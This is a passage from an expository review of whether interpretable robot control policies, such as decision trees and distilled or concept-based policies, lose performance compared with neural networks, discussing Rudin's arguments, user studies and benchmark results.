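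A smaller class of policies can also be harder to search. Engineers can train a neural network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time, whereas finding the best short decision tree is a hard computational problem. The comparison also changes if the "full" class is really one particular network design, because that design may not be able to represent every readable policy.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

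Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises DARPA's chart for having no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

Her evidence comes mainly from three areas:

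- *Crime:* COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs over 130 pieces of information. A list of three learned rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.
- *Credit:* A 2018 competition asked entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well.
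- *Electricity:* On a fixed dataset about failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short list of rules can match a long secret formula, but not that it can match a neural network. However, Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning did no better at predicting reoffending.

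The electricity example is more relevant to robots because robot engineers also revise their systems repeatedly. If they can see that a robot does not go through some doorways because its policy sets a 75 cm minimum width, they can test 72 cm. Through such revisions, a readable policy could eventually outperform an opaque one that was slightly better at first.

Rudin also argues against explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. If a second model built to explain the black box matched it perfectly, we could use that model instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and people can't tell which cases those are. Even when the two models make the same prediction, they may base it on different factors. She would like a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists. As a weaker alternative, she proposes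 requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how well interpretable models perform.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model, such as a distilled decision tree. It is less convincing against narrower explanations, such as "without the coat, the robot would have driven in", because an engineer can check these without reproducing the network.

### Many good models

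Why would a simple model be as good as a complex one? Rudin's answer is the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $L^*$ the lowest error and $\varepsilon$ a small margin, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon\}$$

The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error. If the lowest error is 4% and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 5% or less. Limited data often isn't enough to identify one best model, so the set may be large and varied. The more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, since very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

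She presents this as a reason to expect simple, accurate models, not as proof that they exist. A task could have a million good models, all of them complicated. Even if a simple one exists, it may be hard to find.

Robots also differ from Rudin's main examples in their input. Her strongest evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, but a robot works from images and physical contact. A rule about one pixel is useless, and Rudin agrees that it makes no sense to aim for using as few pixels as possible.

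For images, she instead describes a network that compares parts of a photo with typical parts from its training photos. It might classify a bird by matching its head and throat to those of known sparrows, then adding up the similarity scores. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A person can see which parts matched, but the network is still less interpretable than a short decision tree because it has learned for itself what counts as similar.

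The second difference is that a robot makes many decisions in a row, so small gaps in accuracy can add up. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any action is wrong. If errors are independent, a policy that is right 99.5% of the time completes the task in 61% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time completes it in 37%. This example exaggerates the problem, since real robots can often recover from a mistake, but a small gap in accuracy may still matter much more for a robot than for a single credit decision.

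### A readable policy for mazes

In at least one kind of robot problem, the trade-off provably disappears, if a small decision tree counts as interpretable. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, studied a robot that moves up, down, left or right around rectangular obstacles to reach a goal. They proved that a decision tree of limited depth can always choose a shortest route. In two dimensions, their method works like this:

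1. Draw a line along every side of every obstacle, and two through the goal. The lines divide the maze into cells.
2. Calculate the shortest distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross. These points are the corners of the cells.
3. Build a tree that finds the robot's cell by repeatedly halving the possibilities, first for the column and then for the row.
4. For each corner of that cell, add the robot's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Head for the corner with the lowest total.

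No obstacle lies inside the robot's cell, so the robot can make its horizontal and vertical moves in any order without lengthening the route. Any shortest route can therefore be rearranged to pass through corners.

For $k$ obstacles in $d$ dimensions, the depth of the tree is $O(\log k + 2^d)$. In two dimensions, 100 obstacles produce at most 201 lines in each direction. Finding the column takes about eight tests, finding the row takes another eight, and choosing a corner takes three, for a total of about 19. Doubling the number of obstacles adds about two tests.

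The proof assumes that the robot knows its exact position and that the obstacles are boxes lined up with the grid. It still holds if each move fails with the same fixed probability, but Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise as an open problem. The $2^d$ also grows quickly with $d$. An arm with seven joints might need seven numbers to describe its position, and a cell could then have 128 corners to compare.

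In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection by asking how we know that anyone can read these trees. In the example with 100 obstacles, the robot needs only 19 tests to choose a move, but the maze can have around 40,000 cells, and the tree needs a branch for nearly all of them. A patient person could work out one move by hand, but nobody would read the whole tree.

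### What counts as interpretable

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) offers terms for describing this disagreement. Lipton suggests that simulatability, or how easily a person can work through a model by hand, can be based on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction. The maze tree is large but needs little work per prediction. Lipton also argues that no type of model is interpretable in itself, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

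The performance trade-off therefore depends on what we want people to be able to do:

| Requirement | What it rules out | Likely cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is a tree, equation or set of rules | Neural networks, but not enormous trees | Small in principle, since a huge tree can imitate almost any policy |
| A person can work out one decision by hand | Long calculations | Depends on the task; none in the mazes |
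| A person can read the whole policy | Large policies of any type | Probably the highest |
| People can predict what the robot will do | Erratic behaviour | Possibly none, since a network can behave regularly |
| The robot gives explanations | No type of policy | None necessarily, and the training may help |

Someone who says that the trade-off is a myth and someone who says that it is inevitable may simply have different rows in mind.

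Simulatability is also difficult to measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested it by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and notes that no standard procedure exists. Kohler and colleagues need no volunteers. They rewrite each policy as plain step-by-step code, then measure how long a computer takes to choose an action and how many bytes the code occupies. These two measures roughly correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. They are easy to obtain, but a calculation that a computer does quickly may still be hard for a person.

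Other researchers just limit the size of the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees, while acknowledging that interpretability remains ill-defined.

### Asking people instead of assuming

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether supposedly interpretable models are easier to understand. It reports two studies with 168 people each. People who worked in education saw models that predicted whether a student would fail, and people who worked in property saw models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

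Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box. The black box was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Some participants also saw an explanation from SHAP, a post-hoc method that shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the input most important to the model overall.

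On average, people did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes on either task, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. When asked to name a decision tree's most important input, many people picked the one at the top or bottom of the diagram. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information can confuse people, and that people can understand what a system does without knowing how it works.

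However, these tasks are a weak test of understanding. There were only two possible outputs, so guessing would be right about half the time. A teacher could also predict, without knowing anything about the model, that a student with several past failures will fail again. Everyone had seen a list of the model's most important inputs, so they could partly look up the answer to the second task. Neither task resembles finding a fault, which is when an engineer would most want to read a policy.

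The best black box and the best interpretable model differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy. The gap was wider on a measure of precision for each model's top-ranked quarter of houses, which matters because tax inspectors would have time to visit only a quarter of them. The best black box scored 85% on this measure and the best interpretable model 78%. Participants saw the random forest rather than that black box, and it scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. So the study can't show whether people would have understood the most accurate model.

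Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked 201 medical students to rate how well different models explained their predictions. One group saw predictions of heart disease based on a table of 13 facts about each patient. The other saw predictions of brain tumours based on scans. The researchers measured accuracy separately:

| Model | Heart disease (table) | Brain tumours (images) |
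|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 44% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 58% |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 66% |
| Random forest | 78% | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 89% |

The deep network performed best on both tasks. It was far ahead with the images, but with the table, only linear regression was significantly worse than the other models. The ratings didn't follow DARPA's smooth curve either. Students rated the random forest about as highly as a single decision tree, although researchers usually consider forests much harder to understand. Herm and colleagues think this is because both came with a picture of a tree. If so, the students were rating the picture, and a high rating doesn't mean they could have predicted what a forest of 100 trees would do.

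The image results are weak evidence for a trade-off in robots, even though robots also rely on cameras, because the simpler models did too badly for the comparison to be very informative. About 55% of the scans showed no tumour, so a program that always answered "no tumour" would have beaten linear regression and nearly matched the decision tree. A tree that gets raw pixels is also a poor example of what an interpretable model can do. A fairer test would use measurements such as the size and brightness of a suspicious area.

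In a robot, though, a neural network often makes those measurements. An engineer could then read the tree but not see why a measurement was wrong.

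## What happens to performance when a robot's controller is made interpretable?

Researchers can't work out from mathematics alone how much performance a robot loses when its policy is made readable, so they have built readable controllers and compared them with neural networks on the same tasks. Most made these controllers by distilling a trained network into a simpler policy.

### Learning from the expert's corrections

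The obvious way to distil a network, recording what it does and fitting a decision tree to the recordings, often works badly for robots. Suppose a network (the expert) always drives the lunch robot down the middle of the corridor, so the recordings never show the robot close to a wall. Sooner or later the tree (the student) makes a small steering error and the robot drifts towards the wall, where the tree has no examples to follow.

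DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", solves this by letting the student make its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011. It works like this:

1. The expert drives, and a program records each situation and the expert's action.
2. The program fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree drives, and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
4. The program asks the expert what it would have done in each of those situations and adds the answers to the records.
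5. The program fits a new tree to all the records and goes back to step 3.

After one round, the records include cases where the robot drifts towards the wall, labelled with the expert's correction. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced better policies than recordings of the expert alone, on both simple control problems and simulated robots.

### Which mistakes matter most

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, although some barely matter and others end the task. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which gives each situation $s$ a weight based on how costly a mistake there would be:

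$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the expert's expected total reward if it continues as usual, and $\min_a Q(s,a)$ is its expected total reward after the worst action. The difference between them is almost the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick revealing moments. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the records. In the earlier example, a moment at the top of the staircase would be 58 times as likely to be drawn as one in the empty corridor. The tree therefore uses its limited number of branches mainly for moments when a bad action would lose a lot of reward.

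Bastani and colleagues constructed a small problem to show why counting how often a policy's choices differ from an expert's is a misleading measure of performance. In it, a policy that differs from the expert in almost every situation receives nearly the full reward, while one that differs in only one situation receives none.

On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. A single yes-or-no test with two possible actions was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of only 4%, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to realistically read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports similar growth in tree size, from about 1,800 decision nodes per robot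 at a depth of 15 to about 4,200 at a depth of 20.

Large trees can still be useful because software can check them. On a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree had a perfect average score, but a checking program found that it could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The network it was distilled from didn't lose in that case, so distillation had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues added one node by hand to correct it, and the program then proved that the tree never loses. They couldn't tell whether the network had faults in other cases.

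*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. Distilled trees may therefore lose some performance because of how they are trained, and a better training method could recover it.

### Training a tree without an expert

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees directly by trial and reward. This is difficult because the usual training method adjusts each number slightly in the direction that improves performance, but a slight change to a yes-or-no test usually doesn't change the tree's output.

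The interpretable continuous control tree (ICCT) has two versions of the test at each node. Suppose a node receives the inputs 2 and 3, with weights 2 and 1 and a threshold of 1. To choose a branch, it keeps only the input with the largest weight and calculates $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, which is above zero, so the answer is "yes". Training uses a smooth version of the same test, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, so that the node can be improved in small steps. The finished node tests whether the first input is greater than 0.5.

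Using yes-or-no tests throughout training matters a lot. A smooth tree trained to balance a pole scored 1,000, but its score fell to 5 when the researchers converted it to yes-or-no tests only at the end.

Each branch of an ICCT ends in a short formula instead of a fixed action. In one tree for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the leftmost branch applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. The branch then sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. The table compares two kinds of ICCT with trees distilled by DAgger and with the best of three sizes of ordinary neural network.

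| Average score | DAgger tree | ICCT, two inputs per formula | ICCT, all inputs | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 776.6 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 184.7 | 258.4 | 300.5 | 298.5 |
| Keeping in lane | 395.2 | 458.5 | 476.6 | 478.2 |
| Ring road, one lane | 121.5 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.8 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,249.4 | 1,280.4 | 1,248.6 | 1,239.5 |
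| Figure-of-eight road | 1,113.8 | 1,088.6 | 994.1 | 1,104.3 |

The readable policies match the networks on most tasks. On the multi-lane ring road, the ICCT outperforms the best network by about 3%. Paleja and colleagues report a 33% lead there, but they compare the ICCT with the average of all three networks, one of which did very badly.

Among the readable policies for Lunar Lander, those with shorter formulas scored lower. Policies with one input per formula averaged 190.1, just below the 200 points that count as a successful landing. Allowing two inputs raised the average to 258.4, and allowing all eight raised it to 300.5.

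The researchers also tested the trees on a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan. One tree with four formulas and 49 parameters earned the highest reward and made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. The largest network, with 71,426 parameters, made three unsafe lane changes and once braked so hard that the researchers counted it as a collision. But the four other trees they tried made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes, so a short policy isn't necessarily safe.

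### Reading a policy for a toy car

In the classic MountainCar problem, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill on the right. It has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Kohler and colleagues printed a policy that uses only the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, where positive velocity means that the car is moving right:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:} &\quad 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
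\text{don't push:} &\quad -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630\\
\text{push right:} &\quad -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The car takes the action with the highest score. Here are the scores for two moments at the same position:

| Position | Velocity | Push left | Don't push | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | Push right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | Push left |

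The policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, like someone pushing a child on a swing. A reader can also see this in the formulas, where velocity has a large negative weight in the first line and a positive weight in the third, so moving right favours pushing right.

With a little algebra, a reader can also find the exceptions. Pushing right beats pushing left whenever $v > 0.044x + 0.013$, so at position −0.5 the car still pushes right if it is rolling left more slowly than about 0.009. An engineer could find this in a minute and decide whether it was a problem, but with a large network would have to run many tests and might miss it.

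### Forty thousand small policies

The MountainCar policy comes from a study of about 40,000 distilled policies. Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks from a public collection into linear formulas like those above, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small neural networks. About 35,000 of the policies were for simple control problems, 5,000 for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games.

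Researchers used computing time and program size to estimate how easily a person could work through each policy. On the simple problems, the distilled policies almost always matched the performance of the networks they came from. On the robots and Atari games, they did worse on average. Some fairly simple policies still solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

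No type of policy gave the best compromise between performance and interpretability on every task. The best type was a small neural network for Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong. Simplifying the Lunar Lander policies didn't reduce their reward until they became very simple. Only policies that were simple enough solved Pong, perhaps because simpler policies are less likely to overfit the training data.

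A larger tree or a better training method might still solve Seaquest, because the largest trees had only 128 nodes and the researchers produced far fewer policies for Atari than for the other problems. In Pong, the policies received a list of objects and their positions from another program, which made the game easier than playing from the screen.

### Is a fast program easy to understand?

A computer multiplies 22.592 by 0.02 about as easily as it compares two numbers, while most people find the comparison much easier. Computing time and program size also don't reflect what the inputs mean. A test of "distance to the nearest person" is easier to follow than a test of "input 14", although both could take the same time to run.

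Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by noting that they agree with earlier user studies. Trees scored as easier to work through than neural networks on computing time, which matches what people had found. This gives some support for using the measures to compare broad categories, but it doesn't show that a person would find one 40-node tree easier than another, or that the small network for Lunar Lander is readable at all.

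Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to work out by hand what a driving policy would do, using an ICCT, a written description of an ICCT and a neural network. People were more accurate with the ICCT than with the network. They were also much faster with the ICCT and the description than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people didn't improve with practice, and a picture of the traffic didn't help.

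This is good evidence that people can simulate small trees, but someone can follow the arithmetic without knowing why the car changes lane. The study didn't ask people to find a fault or predict how the car would behave over a whole journey.

### Robots that walk and run

Legged robots are a harder test because they have to coordinate several joints many times a second. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 end points, or leaves. Here are five of them:

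| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walking) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost 44% of the reward on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Kohler and colleagues would still count the HalfCheetah tree as a success, because their threshold for solving that task is 3,000. A readable policy can therefore "solve" a task while performing much worse than the best network. The tree's higher score on Lunar Lander means little, because the network it learned from did not reach the 200 points required for a successful landing.

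Ringer and Tokic then tried to make the trees smaller. Their best method counts how often the robot uses each node, removes the least-used ones and runs the robot again. If the reward has dropped too far, it puts the nodes back and tries removing fewer. This check is needed because a rarely used node may be the one that prevents a fall.

On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine control, the tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32. The 32-leaf tree was one thirty-second of the original size and achieved 78% of the network's score. But scores varied widely between landings, with standard deviations between about 90 and 165, so the drop at 116 leaves and the recovery at 32 could be partly chance. On most tasks, pruning beyond a certain point sharply reduced the reward.

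Other readable policies can do better on such robots. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, distilled expert policies for four gaits of a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, into readable ones. Plain DAgger produced unstable gaits, so they let the expert control the robot at every time step at first, then gradually less often, down to one step in eight. The experts had trained for about 205 hours of simulated time per gait, while distillation needed ten minutes.

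The study tested three kinds of student model. *Boosted trees* add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. *Explainable boosting machines* add up learned lookup tables, each with one or two inputs. *Symbolic regression* searches for a single equation built from operations such as addition and sine.

The boosted trees for walking earned over 10% more reward than the expert. For the other three gaits, both the boosted trees and the lookup tables earned 2% to 7% more than the expert. The equations look the most readable on paper but imitated the expert poorly, explaining only 66% to 73% of the variation in its actions, compared with at least 95% for the other two methods. They worked well when the expert took over every second step, but their performance fell quickly when they controlled the robot with little or no help.

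The student models that performed best were not the easiest to interpret. A person can't easily add up the outputs of many trees in their head, and the lookup tables produce a separate sum for every joint. The analysis of which inputs mattered was also of limited use, because in most cases the most important input for a joint was an action the robot had just taken. An engineer can learn from this that the gait is smooth, but not why the robot puts its foot where it does.

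In *SMOSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025) divided control of the robot between eight linear controllers. At each step, a "router" picks one to move the robot. The researchers trained the router and controllers together, then fitted small decision trees to the router to show when it picks each controller.

On Walker2d, SMOSE used 360 parameters at a time and scored 4,224, close to the 4,358 of a network with about 73,000 parameters. Earlier readable policies had scored only about 1,000. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, SMOSE scored 2,816, better than the largest network but worse than two smaller ones. On Swimmer it scored only 45, while programs produced by simulated evolution reached about 280.

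The Walker2d result suggests that a controller people can inspect doesn't have to lose as much performance as Ringer and Tokic's trees did. But each controller in SMOSE uses 102 weights to turn 17 sensor readings into commands for six joints. A person could work out one command with a calculator, but would struggle to say what the controller does. The small trees that describe the router also only imitate it, so they may be wrong about some of its choices.

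### Steady scores and jerky movement

A tree can match a network's score and still be a worse controller. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart. They gave the tree an extra input, which they call urgency:

$$\text{urgency} = \theta + K_d\,\dot{\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\dot{\theta}$ is how fast the angle is changing and $K_d$ is a fixed number. A pole that leans right but is swinging back to the left is less urgent than one that is still falling. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, so it would need many branches to approximate this combination. With urgency as an input, it can test the combination in a single step. The researchers also added random disturbances while the expert was in control, so that the tree could learn how to recover.

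A decision tree with at most seven tests per decision kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 trials, as did the network. But the network made small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept switching between hard pushes in opposite directions. The pole swung back and forth between two angles instead of staying nearly upright. On a real machine, such switching could wear out the motor.

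The reward didn't reflect this, because the robot earned one point for every step the pole stayed up, however roughly it moved. The paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radians in each direction, which can't be right, because it also counts any tilt beyond about 0.21 radians as a fall.

The jerks occur because each leaf in an ordinary tree holds a fixed force, so a tiny change in angle can switch the robot to a very different force. Putting a formula in each leaf, as ICCTs do, lets the force change gradually, although it can still jump between leaves. Bastani and colleagues used the same idea for their pole-balancing tree and proved that it would bring the pole back upright after small disturbances, at least in a close approximation of the physics. Their earlier tree and the network it came from both earned perfect scores but were not stable in this sense.

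### Trees that use concepts instead of pixels

All these policies receive short lists of meaningful numbers, such as angles and speeds, whereas a robot with a camera receives pixels. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, put a layer of named concepts between the camera and the tree. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the camera image into a list of features.
2. A second layer turns the features into scores between 0 and 1 for statements such as "the fridge door is open" or "the cup contains liquid".
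3. A decision tree uses the scores to choose a skill, such as opening the fridge.
4. A separate learned controller carries out the skill.

The researchers trained the second layer on images from the demonstrations, which GPT-5.1 had labeled with the statements that were true of each image. The robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 after training.

The system was tested on a real robot arm with four tasks. The table shows the results when each method could also use information from the previous step.

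| Average completion | Fruit and snacks | Heating bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptTree | 94.9% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 37.1% |
| Linear formula using the same concepts | 100.0% | 79.7% | 87.3% | 18.2% |
| Vision-language model choosing skills | 43.1% | 68.0% | 19.6% | 5.5% |

The readable policy scored much higher than the black box on completion, which here means the share of a fixed sequence of skills that the policy chose correctly before its first mistake, not the share of tasks that the robot finished. The Coffee task has 11 steps, so ConceptTree chose about four correctly on average before its first mistake. When a policy chose the wrong skill, the researchers recorded the error and had the robot carry out the right one instead.

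The comparison with the vision-language model is also unfair. ConceptTree learned from five demonstrations of each task. Wen and colleagues say the vision-language model chose skills directly from the image and a task description, and they don't report training it on the demonstrations, so it may have lost points for choosing a sensible order that differed from the demonstrated one. In the fruit task, for example, putting the orange in the fridge before the mango counts as a mistake. Since the correct sequence never changes, a program that always output the same steps would score 100% without using the image.

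An ordinary neural network trained on the same demonstrations would be a fairer comparison, but the study didn't include one. The linear formula used the same concepts as the tree, so it is a good comparison for the narrower question of whether the form of the readable policy matters. The tree did better on three of the four tasks, so the form made a difference.

The clearest benefit is in diagnosing errors. In one trial, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The cause was visible in the tree, which required a score above 0.578 for "bread inside microwave" when the actual score was 0.555. When the researchers set the score to 1, the tree's output changed to closing the door. An engineer would know from this to improve how the robot recognises bread in a microwave rather than change the tree.

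The tree can't show why the score was too low, because a neural network produces the score. The concept scores may also not measure exactly what their names suggest. Training rewards the concept layer both for matching GPT-5.1's labels and for helping to predict the next skill, so a score named "cup contains liquid" could also reflect other clues about how far the task has progressed. When the researchers increased the reward for predicting the next skill and allowed deeper trees, completion on Coffee rose as high as 80.4%. This looks like a trade-off, since the robot chose better when its concepts were less tied to their names and its tree was harder to read.

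The controllers that carry out the skills are also opaque, so if the robot chooses to pour the cola and then spills it, the tree does not show why. The controllers learned from demonstrations and human corrections, and each reached a success rate of over 90% after about an hour of training.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies produced a readable policy that works from raw images and spoken or written instructions and matches a current VLA on a broad range of tasks. Some readable policies match neural networks, but only on one task at a time, and most of these are given information that a robot in a kitchen would have to extract from its cameras.

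Kohler and colleagues found no small policy that could handle Seaquest's 180 inputs, and a single colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. ConceptTree reduces such an image to between 11 and 21 statements, but a language model proposed the statements for each task and people checked them in advance. A robot that had to follow any reasonable request would need statements about objects and situations that nobody had listed. Its tree would probably grow as statements were added. ConceptTree already needed 55 decision nodes for making coffee, which is a lot to read.
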